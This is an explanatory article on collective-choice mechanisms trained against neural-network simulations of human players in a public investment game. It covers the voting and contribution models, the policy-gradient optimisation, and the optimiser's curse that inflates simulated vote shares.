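# Collective-choice rules trained on simulated people, and how they are tested on real ones

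## What a learned collective-choice rule is, and the game used to test it

A collective-choice rule takes something from each member of a group, such as a ballot or a payment, and returns one outcome for the whole group, such as a winner or a division of money. People have written such rules by hand for centuries. More recently, researchers have begun to set a goal, such as winning the most votes, and have a computer adjust the rule until it scores well. This takes millions of trial runs, far more than volunteers can supply, so the rule is trained on neural networks that imitate people. Researchers record how real people play at the start, and test whether the finished rule works on real people at the end.

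The *Social Choice Theory* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the subject as the study of procedures that combine individual inputs (votes, preferences, judgments) into collective outputs. An aggregation rule, such as majority rule, is a function that assigns a decision to every possible combination of votes. Three voters choosing between two options can vote in eight combinations, and each combination can have three results (either option or a tie), so there are 3⁸, or 6,561, possible rules. Most of them are absurd, and theorists narrow the choice by setting conditions a rule must meet. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds in the right direction when a voter changes sides. For three or more options, Kenneth Arrow proved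 that no method of combining preferences satisfies five conditions that each look reasonable.

Mechanism design, a branch of economics, also takes into account that people react to the rule. *Popular information* (2007), the Nobel Prize's public account of the work behind that year's economics prize, gives the definition by Leonid Hurwicz, who began the theory: a mechanism is a game in which participants send messages and a pre-set rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. Since participants choose their messages with the outcome in mind, the designer has to predict those choices. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) give the example of a sealed-bid sale in *Deep mechanism design*, an overview of the field. If the winner pays the winning bid, buyers have a reason to bid less than the object is worth to them, but if the winner pays only the second-highest bid, a rational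 buyer does best by bidding the true value.

Such results depend on strong assumptions about behaviour and cover only simple cases. Tacchetti and colleagues note that theorists have only a partial solution even for an auction of two items to two bidders. These limits are why researchers are interested in learned mechanisms. A mechanism, in the broad sense used here, is any rule that turns what participants do into a collective outcome. A learned mechanism is one whose parameters are set by optimisation rather than by a designer.

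### Voting for a mechanism, and a mechanism that counts votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), tests mechanisms that divide money. People pay into a common fund, and the mechanism sets the payouts. They vote only after playing under two mechanisms, choosing the one they would like to play under again. The researchers trained their mechanism to win as many of those votes as possible.

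In other systems, the mechanism is itself a voting rule that turns people's preferences into a decision. Tacchetti and colleagues mention systems for matching charitable donations to recipients, for setting priorities among patients who need a kidney, and for deciding what an autonomous vehicle should do in a hypothetical moral dilemma. The designers ask people what matters to them and combine the answers with a rule such as the Borda score, which adds up points from each voter's ranking.

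When a model of a person is used only to help design a mechanism that people then vote on, real voters can still reject the mechanism. When the mechanism counts ballots predicted by the model, a prediction error can change the winner, and there is no later election to correct it.

A designer can also leave votes out of the objective. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour on a common pool resource problem*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) trained a mechanism to raise players' total earnings.

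### Why the players are simulated

Koster and colleagues write that training against live people would have been "prohibitively costly and time-consuming". The training procedure adjusted the mechanism 10,000 times. For each adjustment it simulated two batches of 512 games, one under the mechanism in training and one under a rival, and collected 2,048 simulated votes. That is a little over ten million games. A session with real people took 20 to 30 minutes and paid each of them up to £8. If a group of four had to play every pair of games, the run would have needed about twenty million paid places, at a cost of up to £160 million. Because each adjustment depends on the votes on the last one, the sessions would also have had to run one after another. Ten thousand 20-minute sessions would take about 139 days without a break, with 2,048 people on hand throughout.

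Such a project collects far less data from people than from simulated players. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), a second study of the same game by an overlapping team, recruited 1,656 people, paid them an average of $18 an hour, and spent about $40,000 in all. Its simulated players supplied 1,000 games for every adjustment, and the last stage of training alone had 10,000 adjustments. Each training run took a few hours on a single graphics processor.

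Economists have long built, and worried about, agent-based models, in which artificial buyers, workers or firms follow simple policies and the modeller watches what the economy does. Tacchetti and colleagues cite the AI Economist, a learned tax planner tested on artificial citizens who gathered materials and built houses to maximise their own utility. It arrived at marginal tax rates above 50% at every level of income, and up to 80% for people on lower incomes. Few governments would consider such a scheme. A planner can fully optimise a policy for artificial citizens and still produce one that does not suit real people.

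DeepMind's researchers tried to reduce that risk with imitation learning. They trained networks to reproduce recorded human choices, without first assuming what people want. In a summary for general readers, Koster and colleagues say that this simulated population could "generate limitless data". It could generate limitless games, but the information about people in those games is still limited to what the recorded groups did.

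### The public investment game

Both 2022 studies use the same game, in which four players play ten rounds. At the start of each round, every player receives an endowment of coins, which stays the same from round to round. A randomly chosen head player gets 10 coins, and the three tail players all get the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins. Each player then privately divides the endowment, in whole coins, between a private account, where coins keep their value, and a common fund. The fund is multiplied by 1.6, and the mechanism divides all of it among the players. A player's return for the round is the payout from the fund plus the coins kept in the private account.

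Equal sharing of the fund invites free riding, in which a player profits from other people's contributions while making none. A coin in the fund becomes 1.6 coins, and the contributor gets back a quarter of that, or 0.4 of a coin. Each coin contributed therefore costs its owner 0.6, whatever the others do. Suppose all four players have 10 coins. If nobody contributes, each ends the round with 10. If everybody contributes everything, the fund grows from 40 to 64 and each ends with 16. But a player who keeps all 10 coins while the other three give theirs also collects a quarter of 48, and ends with 22. Balaguer and colleagues point out that the only Nash equilibrium under equal sharing (a set of choices from which no player could gain by deviating alone) is for everyone to contribute nothing.

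In the main experiments of Koster and colleagues, each session opened with ten practice rounds of equal sharing, so that players could experience this dilemma. They then played ten rounds under one mechanism and ten under another, voted for one of the two, and finished with four more rounds for additional pay. Each of the group's four votes added 25 percentage points to the chance that these last rounds would use the mechanism the voter chose, so no player could gain by voting against their own preference.

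Players knew only that a "referee" named A or B was redistributing the money, and had to work out how each mechanism operated from what they received. The screens, which Koster and colleagues reproduce in the preprint of the study, showed the payouts under an equal split beside the amounts after the referee's intervention. This makes equal division look like the default, which could in principle have influenced the votes. The team ran extra sessions with a block of proportional payouts after the practice rounds, and report almost identical performance in the conditions they checked, though they do not give the data.

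### Three mechanisms written by hand

Koster and colleagues introduce the problem by asking whether two people who pay in the same sum should get the same share back when that sum is a fraction of what one has and everything the other has. The study's three hand-written mechanisms handle this case differently. Here, *c* is a player's contribution, *e* is the endowment, *C* is the sum of all four contributions and *y* is the payout.

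Strict egalitarian divides the fund into four equal parts and takes no account of who gave what:

$$y_i = \frac{1.6\,C}{4}$$

Libertarian returns to each player their own contribution with its growth, which in effect turns the common fund into four private investments:

$$y_i = 1.6\,c_i$$

Liberal egalitarian holds people responsible for what they do with their endowment but not for its size. It shares the fund in proportion to the fraction of the endowment that each player gave. With $\rho_i = c_i/e_i$ for that fraction, and *P* for the sum of the four fractions,

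$$y_i = 1.6\,C\,\frac{\rho_i}{P}$$

In a round with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, the head player might contribute 5 coins and each tail player all 4. The 17 coins in the fund grow to 27.2. The players contributed 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 of their endowments, which add up to 3.5, so under the liberal egalitarian rule the head player gets one seventh of the fund and each tail player gets two sevenths.

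| Mechanism | Payout to head player | Payout to each tail player | Head player's return for the round | Each tail player's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

Every tail player does best under liberal egalitarian, so on these numbers alone it would win any vote by three to one. But their advantage over libertarian depends on the head player's contribution, and the head player ends the round with 8.9 coins (fourth column) when contributing nothing would have left 10. If the head player notices this and stops contributing, the fund holds only the tail players' 12 coins, grows to 19.2, and pays them 6.4 each, the same as under libertarian.

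Under liberal egalitarian, whether the head player gains by contributing depends on how much the others have. When everyone contributes everything, the mechanism pays all four players the same, and that share is less than the head player's original 10 coins whenever the tail players have fewer than 5 each. Real players behaved roughly as this suggests. In an experiment with 756 people, Koster and colleagues found that under liberal egalitarian the tail players quickly learned to contribute when they had 2 or 4 coins, while the head player's contributions stayed flat. Head players also gave less when the others had less. Contributions rose over the ten rounds under libertarian, which returns 1.6 coins to players for each coin they contribute, and fell under strict egalitarian. The strict egalitarian figures come from the practice block, which always came first, so unfamiliarity with the game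 may have affected them, but the team saw a nearly identical pattern in a later experiment that balanced the order of the mechanisms.

A designer who wants votes has a reason to move money towards the tail players, who are three of the four voters. But with endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, the head player holds 10 of the group's 16 coins, and a mechanism that drives that player away has little left to share. Balaguer and colleagues add two unknowns that can't be worked out from the payout formulas: how fast people notice what a mechanism rewards, and how far they vote for their own income rather than for what seems fair.

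Koster and colleagues place the three formulas in a larger space defined by two adjustable numbers. One sets how much a payout depends on the player's own contribution rather than the other players' average contribution, and the other sets whether contributions count in coins or as fractions of the endowment. Their learned mechanism can also use rules outside this space. It is a neural network that takes the endowments, contributions and fractions of the current round and produces four shares that add up to one. It could reproduce the one seventh and two sevenths of the worked round, or pay nothing to anyone who gives less than some threshold.

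### From recorded play to a new election

The researchers find those shares in a cycle. They first record groups of people playing the game under some existing mechanisms. From the recordings they build simulated participants, which predict how much a person would contribute next and which of two mechanisms that person would vote for. They then optimise the mechanism to win as many of the simulated participants' votes as possible. Next they freeze it, recruit people who have not played before, and have them play under the new mechanism and a rival and vote between the two. They add these games to the recordings to improve the simulated participants, and can then repeat the cycle. Koster and colleagues ran the cycle more than once to produce their Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism (HCRM), which real players preferred to all three hand-written mechanisms. Balaguer and colleagues started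 from a random mechanism and stopped after seven rounds, when further optimisation no longer meaningfully increased its simulated votes.

It is hard to infer how real people will respond from success against simulated ones, and not only because accurate networks are hard to build. Tacchetti and colleagues call the problem a paradox, because finding a good mechanism requires a good model of how people respond to it, and training that model requires recordings of people who have already played under the mechanism. No such recordings exist while the mechanism is being optimised. The simulated vote share is therefore a forecast about a mechanism that nobody has yet played under, based on how people behaved under a different one.

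## How simulated participants are built and checked

Each simulated participant combines a contribution model and a voting model. In the study that produced HCRM, the contribution model was a neural network fitted to recorded play, and the voting model was a one-line formula.

### The contribution model

After each round, Koster and colleagues' network receives 16 numbers: each of the four players' endowment, contribution and payout, and each contribution as a fraction of the endowment. Real players could read or work out the same figures from their results screen. The researchers divided the coin amounts by 10 to bring all the inputs into a similar range. The network uses these numbers to predict what one of the four, the focal player, will contribute next.

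Someone who has had poor returns for five rounds may behave differently from someone who has had one bad round, so the network is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from one round to the next. It uses a common design called long short-term memory (LSTM), with 16 memory units. In each round, learned "gates" with values between 0 and 1 determine how much of the old memory stays, how much new information enters, and how much of the result reaches the prediction.

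The inputs pass through a layer of 64 units, then through the memory, and then to 11 outputs, one for each contribution from 0 to 10 coins. The program rules out any contribution larger than the focal player's endowment and turns the remaining outputs into probabilities. For a player with 4 coins, it produces five probabilities, one for each contribution from 0 to 4. Judging by its layer sizes, the network has about 6,500 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards.

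Predicting a probability for each possible contribution is more useful here than predicting a single amount. Koster and colleagues found that most head players contributed nothing, half or everything in the first round. If a model predicted the average, nearly all simulated players would give a middling amount, and there would be no free riders or full contributors. With probabilities, the simulation can draw each player's contribution at random and reproduce all three groups.

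Training adjusts the network to reduce its cross-entropy loss. For one decision, the loss is

$$-\ln p(c)$$

where *c* is the number of coins the person really contributed and *p*(*c*) is the probability the network gave to that number. If the network gave it 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave it 10%, the loss is 2.30. Confident mistakes are expensive.

Koster and colleagues added two terms to this loss. The first, with a weight of 0.1, is the entropy of the prediction (how evenly the probability is spread over the possible contributions). They do not state its sign, but such a term normally rewards spread-out predictions, to prevent overconfident predictions in situations the network has rarely seen. If it does so here, it would also make the simulated players a little more random than real ones. The second, with a weight of 0.00001, penalises large parameters, which discourages the network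 from memorising individual games. Training took 30,000 updates and less than six hours on ordinary processors.

### The recorded games

The training data consisted of 4,809 ten-round blocks from pilot experiments, played under various mechanisms, including earlier versions of HCRM. The preprint reports random endowments of between 1 and 10 coins in 1,300 blocks, equal endowments in 966, and endowments of 10, 5, 4 and 3 in 1,271. Of the four unequal patterns that the team later used in its elections, two (10, 2, 2, 2 and 10, 4, 4, 4) appeared in only 648 blocks combined, and the other two (10, 6, 6, 6 and 10, 8, 8, 8) appeared in none.

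When a player in these games timed out twice, the program replaced them with a bot that contributed at random. The journal article mentions "a handful" of pilot games with dropouts, but by the preprint's count, 2,318 blocks (48%) lost at least one player and only 2,491 kept all four to the end. The team did not train the network to imitate the bots, but the network did learn from the remaining people's reactions to sharing a fund with a partner who ignored everything they did. The researchers excluded games with dropouts from the elections, so many of the people in the training data had been in a different situation from those the network was meant to predict.

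The team checked the network on 288 blocks from 384 newly recruited people, who played under conditions as close as possible to those of the planned elections. This hold-out set included the two endowment patterns missing from the training data. That was a fairly mild test of generalisation, because the network had already been trained on players with 6 or 8 coins, though in other combinations.

The team also used the hold-out set to choose the network's design. They compared layer widths, numbers of memory units, learning rates and kinds of regularisation, and picked the combination with the lowest loss on those 288 blocks. The loss on these blocks makes the chosen design look slightly more accurate than it is, since it may have won partly by luck. An unbiased estimate would need data from other players, not used to choose the design. Koster and colleagues do not report the loss, so readers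 can't tell how much better the network predicts than, for example, a rule that everyone repeats their last contribution.

### A formula for votes

During the pilots, the team found that the best predictor of a person's vote was relative payout, the payout from the fund divided by that person's endowment. They therefore built the voting model on this one quantity. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are a player's relative payouts under mechanisms A and B, each added up over ten rounds, the probability of a vote for A is

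$$p(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4\,(R_A-R_B)}}$$

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When the two sums are equal, the player has a 50% chance of voting for each mechanism. The chance of a vote for A is 67% when A pays 0.5 more (an exponent of −0.7), 80% when it pays 1 more, and 94% when it pays 2 more. The slope, 1.4, sets how sharply votes respond to payouts. Koster and colleagues report that a wide range of slopes led to similar mechanisms.

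Dividing by the endowment means that winning a poorer player's vote takes fewer coins. A difference of 0.5 amounts to 5 coins over the whole game for a player with 10 coins per round, but 1 coin for a player with 2. Training a mechanism on these votes therefore creates an incentive to favour the tail players, even apart from how many of them there are.

The formula also has no term for coins that a player keeps in the private account, so a simulated player can vote for the mechanism that leaves it with fewer coins. Suppose each of the four players starts every round with 10 coins. Under mechanism A, one of them contributes all 10 each round and gets 12 back. Under B, the same player contributes nothing and still gets 8 from the fund. The player ends each round with 12 coins under A and 18 under B. But the relative payouts are 1.2 under A and 0.8 under B, a difference of 4 over ten rounds,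 so the formula gives the player a more than 99% chance of voting for A.

The formula also leaves out what the other players receive, how well the group does, whether the division seems fair, and whether players can understand the mechanism. After the elections, the team could use thousands of real votes to examine some of these omissions. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted votes for HCRM from three differences between the two games: the voter's relative payout, the voter's payout in plain coins, and the group's total contributions. They did this for the three hand-written rivals and for a mechanism trained on purely self-interested simulated players. The table gives the t-statistics, each of which is an estimate divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 or below about −2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

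| Rival to HCRM | Relative payout | Payout in coins | Group's total contributions | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.7 | 1.93 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Libertarian | 2.45 | 3.72 | −1.7 | 5.57 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 4.15 | 5.31 | −1.5 | 3.21 |
| Trained on self-interested players | 3.41 | 1.29 | 0.16 | 1.81 |

Relative payout is the only predictor with a detectable effect against all four rivals, which supports the team's choice. However, payout in coins has the larger t-statistic against libertarian and liberal egalitarian, so relative payout is not clearly the best predictor in every case. The group's total contributions had no detectable effect, and the researchers say regressions with the Gini coefficient or the other players' payouts fitted less well. This suggests that adding a simple dislike of inequality would not have improved the formula much.

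Payouts and contributions do not fully explain the preference for HCRM, however. The intercept, which measures the preference that remains after accounting for them, is large when HCRM is compared with libertarian and liberal egalitarian. Koster and colleagues attribute it to variables outside the regression and say that the debriefing answers explain part of it.

Players gave those answers straight after voting, in response to seven questions about which of the two referees better fitted a description: everyone doing better, the player individually doing better, the majority doing better, fairness, encouraging collaboration, leniency, and transparency or predictability. Every answer except the one on leniency predicted the vote. The answer about the player's own earnings was by far the strongest predictor, with a t-statistic of about 26, and the researchers conclude that voting was "mostly,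 but not exclusively, self-interested". The answers on fairness and transparency are harder to interpret because players gave them after voting. Some may have called a referee fairer because they had just voted for it, and the survey can't distinguish this from a real concern for fairness.

### Learning the votes from data

For HCMD-zero, Balaguer and colleagues replaced the formula with a voting model fitted to recorded votes. It takes the endowment, contribution and payout of each of the four players in each of ten rounds, which makes 120 numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds them up to a score for the game. The same weights score the second game. A softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, then gives the chance of a vote for each:

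$$p(A)=\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

This is again a logistic function of a difference, but the data determine what goes into the scores. Endowments are the same in both games, so they cancel out, leaving 80 weights that can affect the vote.

The learned model can represent some motives that the formula cannot. A negative weight on the player's own contributions would represent the cost of paying into the fund, and weights on the others' payouts would represent goodwill or envy. The model is still linear, so it cannot represent a voter who dislikes getting either much more or much less than the others. It also cannot divide a payout by an endowment, although relative payout was the most consistent predictor in the regression above. One extra coin changes its score by the same amount for a player with an endowment of 2 coins as for a player with 10.

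In each round of data collection for the voting model, a group played two games under the same version of the mechanism, and its members voted for the game they preferred. The two games therefore differed only through chance variation in how people played. This kept the model from just learning which mechanism was popular, but it also meant that the model learned from small differences and then had to predict votes between mechanisms that treat people quite differently. The first round of data came from 73 groups, which gave at most 292 votes to fit the model's 120 weights, and the team penalized large weights to limit overfitting.

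The contribution model of HCMD-zero was a smaller version of the earlier network, with 4 memory units in the first three rounds of the cycle and 8 afterwards. The paper lists endowments, contributions and fractions contributed among the model's inputs, but not payouts. The list may be abbreviated, since Balaguer and colleagues describe the network as similar to the earlier one. If it is complete, the omission is a serious limitation, because simulated players can only learn what the mechanism does from their payouts. Without them, their contributions could not change in response to a new mechanism until the researchers had collected new data and refitted the network.

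### Players built without recorded play

If people simply learn to earn as much as they can, the recordings are unnecessary. To test this idea, Koster and colleagues also built rational players, which adjust their contributions to raise their own return. A rational player *i* has a number $g_i$, called its generosity, which determines its contribution:

$$c_i^t=\frac{e_i}{1+e^{-g_i^t}}$$

(In the denominator, *e* is the usual mathematical constant, and $e_i$ is the endowment.) At a generosity of 0 the player gives half its endowment. After each round, the generosity moves in whichever direction would have raised the player's return:

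$$g_i^{t+1}=g_i^t+\alpha_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial g_i^t}\left[y_i^t+e_i-c_i^t\right]$$

The bracketed term is the return for the round, and $\alpha_i$ is a learning rate. For each player, the program draws the learning rate from a gamma distribution with a mean of 3 and the initial generosity from a normal distribution centered on 0.

A player with 10 coins, a generosity of 0 and a learning rate of 3 starts by contributing 5 coins. Under equal sharing, each contributed coin costs the player 0.6, and one unit of generosity at this point adds 2.5 coins to the contribution, so the derivative of the payoff with respect to generosity is −1.5. Multiplying by the learning rate lowers generosity to −4.5, and the player contributes about 0.1 of a coin in the next round. Under the libertarian mechanism, each contributed coin gains the player 0.6, and the contribution rises to 9.9 coins. Real contributions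 also fell under equal sharing and rose under libertarian, but over ten rounds rather than one. Players with larger endowments learn faster in this model because the derivative is proportional to the endowment. With 2 coins, the same player under equal sharing would go from contributing 1 coin to about 0.6.

Rational players know the mechanism exactly, whereas real players had to work it out from their payouts. But rational players consider only the current round and assume that nobody else will change what they do, so they can't contribute now to encourage others later. They are also rational only when they contribute. To avoid putting them at a disadvantage, the team had them vote by the same formula as the imitation players, which can lead them to vote against the mechanism that earned them more. Real players later preferred HCRM to the mechanism trained on these rational players, though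 both mechanisms share a voting model derived from human data and differ only in how their simulated players contributed.

### Predicting one move and running a whole game

There are two ways to check whether a contribution model behaves like a person. In next-move prediction, which machine-learning researchers call teacher forcing, the model is given what real people did up to some round, predicts the next contribution, and receives the real one before predicting again. In free-running simulation, the model is given only the starting conditions. It produces a contribution, the mechanism pays out, and the model bases its next prediction on its own earlier output.

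Small errors accumulate only when the model runs freely. Suppose real players with a contribution of $x_t$ in one round contribute $x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+b$ in the next, and a model has the right *a* and *b* but always predicts ε coins too few. In next-move prediction every forecast starts from the real $x_t$, so the error is ε each time. In a free-running game, the forecast starts from the model's previous output, which is already too low by some amount $d_t$. The new shortfall is

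$$d_{t+1}=a\,d_t+\varepsilon$$

If the first round is right, the shortfall after *t* predictions is $\varepsilon(1+a+a^2+\dots+a^{t-1})$. When people's choices do not depend on earlier ones (*a* = 0), it stays at ε. With *a* = 0.5 it levels off at 2ε. If people tend to repeat what they did before (*a* = 1), it grows by ε every round. In this last case, if four real players each give 5 coins every round and each prediction adds 0.2 coins to the shortfall, the simulated players give only 3.2 coins each by the tenth round. Over the ten rounds they contribute 164 coins in total instead of 200.

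In the investment game, an error can also spread between players. If one network predicts too low a contribution, the fund shrinks and payouts fall, and all four networks take those figures as input for the next round. The game may then drift into situations that the recordings hardly cover, where each new prediction is likely to be worse.

A model can predict people's next moves well and still be useless for designing mechanisms. If people usually repeat their last contribution, a model that always copies it will predict well. But in a simulation run on its own predictions, its players would keep contributing the same amount whatever the mechanism paid them, so a mechanism could take everything from the head player without shrinking the fund.

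Feeding recorded contributions into the optimisation would cause the same problem. In the worked round with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, the head player contributed 5 coins and the tail players 4 each. If those contributions were fixed, the mechanism could win three votes by splitting the whole fund of 27.2 coins among the tail players, about 9.1 each. The simulation has to let the head player respond, and no recording contains that response. Koster and colleagues therefore let the networks run on their own output throughout the optimisation, and note that the payouts might differ from any in the human data.

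The main checks in both 2022 studies, however, measured how well the networks predicted a participant's next move. Koster and colleagues chose their network by its cross-entropy on the hold-out games. Balaguer and colleagues chose theirs by testing on a random 30% of the recorded data, which came from the same versions of the mechanism as the other 70%. Its accuracy fell on data from later versions. A good score under familiar conditions is weak evidence that a model will predict well under new ones. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested language models trained on recorded choices, in the style of a model called Centaur. The models were almost equally good at predicting new participants' choices in familiar experiments, but differed widely in how well they predicted choices in new experiments.

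A figure in the preprint of the HCRM study compares the contributions of simulated and real players over whole games, round by round, for each endowment pattern and four mechanisms. Koster and colleagues note that the plots look similar but give no measure of the difference, and they don't state in the caption whether the networks were fed their own earlier output.

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the common-pool study mentioned earlier, later made a clearer comparison in a longer game. It compared simulated games, in which four players receive resources from a shared pool and decide how much to return, with games played by 160 new groups of people, 40 under each of four mechanisms. One was a learned mechanism that did not appear in the simulated players' training data. The comparison covered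 the players' total earnings, the Gini coefficient, the number of players still receiving resources, and the round in which the pool ran out. Each game lasted up to 40 rounds, so errors had much more time to build up than they would in ten rounds.

The researchers write that "without exception, the overlap is striking" between the simulated and real results. They show the overlap in plots but do not quantify it in the main text. The comparison uses group totals, so it could miss errors that cancel out, such as one simulated player returning too much and another too little.

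## How the mechanism is optimised, and why its simulated score is too high

Before training, HCRM, a neural network, divided the fund more or less arbitrarily. Koster and colleagues then adjusted it over 10,000 updates to win more of the simulated participants' votes.

### From contributions to shares

In each round the network receives 12 numbers: every player's endowment, contribution and fraction contributed. It is a graph network, a design that represents the players as points and joins each pair with arrows in both directions. A small function, $\varphi_a$, turns the figures of the sender *s* and the receiver *r* of an arrow into 32 numbers. Another function, $\varphi_x$, combines a player's own figures with the sum of all the arrows that reach that player:

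$$a_{s,r}=\varphi_a(x_s,\,x_r),\qquad x'_r=\varphi_x\Big(\sum_s a_{s,r},\;x_r\Big)$$

Here $x_r$ stands for the three figures of player *r*. A second pass, with its own functions, takes these results and a summary of the whole group, and gives each player a single score, $z_i$. A softmax then turns the four scores into shares of the fund:

$$\text{share}_i=\frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The shares are always positive and add up to one, so the mechanism cannot create or keep money. To give the head player one seventh and each tail player two sevenths, as in the earlier worked round, the network would have to score each tail player 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) higher than the head player.

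The order in which the players are listed doesn't affect what each one receives, because the network applies the same functions to every player and every pair, and a sum is the same in any order. If players 2 and 3 swap positions, their shares swap too. An ordinary network with 12 input slots would have separate weights for each slot, and could learn by accident to pay player 3 more than player 2 for the same contribution. The graph network's design guarantees that it satisfies the condition in May's theorem that a rule should treat everyone alike. Judging by the layer sizes, it has about 7,700 adjustable numbers.

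### Raising the expected votes

Each update uses 512 pairs of simulated games, with one game in each pair played under the mechanism being trained and the other under a rival. The pairs are split into eight groups of 64 that differ in the tail players' endowments. The head player always has 10 coins, while the tail players each have 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 10, depending on the group. The voting formula gives the probability that each player prefers the mechanism being trained, and the sum of the four probabilities is its expected number of votes, *J*. A mechanism that ties with its rival has a *J* of 2.

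To improve the mechanism, the program needs the gradient of *J*, which measures how the expected votes would change if each parameter changed slightly. Most of the calculation is smooth: parameters determine shares, shares determine payouts, and payouts determine votes. The contributions break the chain, because simulated players draw whole numbers of coins at random. A slightly higher payout changes the probability of contributing 5 coins, but it doesn't turn a 5 into a 5.01. Koster and colleagues therefore differentiate a substitute, called a surrogate objective:

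$$S=J+\bot(J)\times\sum_{i}\sum_{t=2}^{10}\log p\big(\bot(c_i^t)\big)$$

The symbol ⊥ means "treat this as a constant when taking the gradient". The first term, *J*, captures the direct effect of changing players' payouts while their contributions stay the same. The second captures the effect on what they contribute. It weights the log-probability of every contribution in the game by the votes the game produced, so the update makes contributions more likely if they came from games with many votes. The simulated players' parameters are fixed, so the mechanism can influence their contributions only through what it pays them. The sum starts at round 2 because players choose their first contribution before they see any payout.

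Suppose that paying the head player slightly more in one round reduces the expected votes for the mechanism by 0.05, because the tail players get less. It also raises the chance that the head player contributes in the next round by 10 percentage points. The group casts 2.4 votes for the mechanism when the head player contributes and 1.6 otherwise, so this adds 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 expected votes. An update based only on the first term would lower the head player's payout. With both terms, the update raises it, for a net gain of 0.03 expected votes.

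This approach is a policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Koster and colleagues also subtract the batch average from *J*, so games with more votes than average push the mechanism in the opposite direction from games with fewer. This makes the estimated gradient less noisy.

### Choosing an opponent

Since a vote compares two mechanisms, the training needed a rival, and the team chose it by simulation. The candidates came from the two-number family that contains the three hand-written mechanisms:

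$$y_i=v\,y_i^{\text{rel}}+(1-v)\,y_i^{\text{abs}}$$

$$y_i^{\text{abs}}=1.6\,\big[w\,c_i+(1-w)\,\bar c_{-i}\big],\qquad y_i^{\text{rel}}=1.6\,\frac{C}{P}\,\big[w\,\rho_i+(1-w)\,\bar\rho_{-i}\big]$$

A bar with the subscript −*i* means the average over the other three players. *w* is the weight on the player's own contribution, and *v* is the weight on contributions measured as fractions of the endowment rather than in coins. Both lie between 0 and 1. With *w* = 1, the formula gives the libertarian rule when *v* = 0 and the liberal egalitarian rule when *v* = 1. With *w* = ¼, everyone's contribution has equal weight, so *v* makes no difference and the formula gives the strict egalitarian rule.

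The team then ran a round-robin tournament of simulated elections between the mechanisms and estimated the votes from 4,096 games. The preprint by Koster and colleagues gives results for nine mechanisms, with each of the two parameters set to 0, ½ or 1. Liberal egalitarian beat all the others. It won about 65% of the votes against mechanisms with *w* = 0, under which a player gains nothing by contributing, and about 58% against those with *w* = ½. It did less well against the other two mechanisms with *w* = 1, winning 53.3% against libertarian and 50.6% against an even mixture of libertarian and liberal egalitarian. Strict egalitarian is not among the nine because its *w* is ¼.

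The researchers found no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the tournament had a clear winner, and they trained HCRM against it. If the simulated players had been wrong about which hand-written mechanism was strongest, HCRM would have been trained against too weak an opponent. Real voters later agreed with the simulated players, at least in that liberal egalitarian was the hand-written mechanism hardest for HCRM to beat. HCMD-zero was trained against copies of itself, so no opponent had to be chosen.

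### Why picking the best score selects for error

Let $V(m)$ be the share of votes that mechanism *m* would win among real people, and $\hat V(m)$ its share among simulated ones. The difference between them is the model's error:

$$\hat V(m)=V(m)+\varepsilon(m)$$

The optimiser maximises the simulated score, which is the sum of a mechanism's score with real people and the simulation's error, because it can't measure either part separately. A mechanism can score well because real people would like it or because the simulated players overrate it, and the highest-scoring mechanism probably benefits from both. The error in its score is therefore positive on average, even if the errors across all mechanisms average zero.

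Suppose 100 mechanisms would each win exactly 50% of real votes, and the simulation estimates each share with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The largest of the 100 errors is on average 2.5 standard deviations above zero, or 7.5 points, so the mechanism with the highest simulated share scores about 57.5%, even though it would tie in a real election. The highest score would be about 54.6% with 10 mechanisms and about 61.6% with 10,000, so a wider search makes the score more misleading.

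This result is the optimiser's curse, which Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described for decision analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let *m*\* be the mechanism with the highest simulated share and *m*′ the one that is truly best. Then

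$$\hat V(m^*)-V(m^*)\;\ge\;\hat V(m^*)-V(m')\;\ge\;\hat V(m')-V(m')$$

The first step holds because no mechanism has a higher true share than *m*′, and the second because none has a higher simulated share than *m*\*. The last expression is the error for *m*′. Since *m*′ does not depend on the outcome of the search, its error averages zero. The average error of the simulated winner, *m*\*, is therefore at least zero.

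The curse is largest when the options are equally good. If the true shares of the 100 mechanisms also varied, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would score about 60.6% in simulation and get 55.3% in reality. The search would have found a better-than-average mechanism, but half of its apparent advantage would be error. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. The 2006 paper mistakenly gave 0.22, an error that Smith and Winkler (2007) traced to their simulation model in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

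Goodhart's law is the broader observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) follows a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant and distinguishes at least four ways this can happen. It equates one of them, regressional Goodhart, with the optimiser's curse. Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated.

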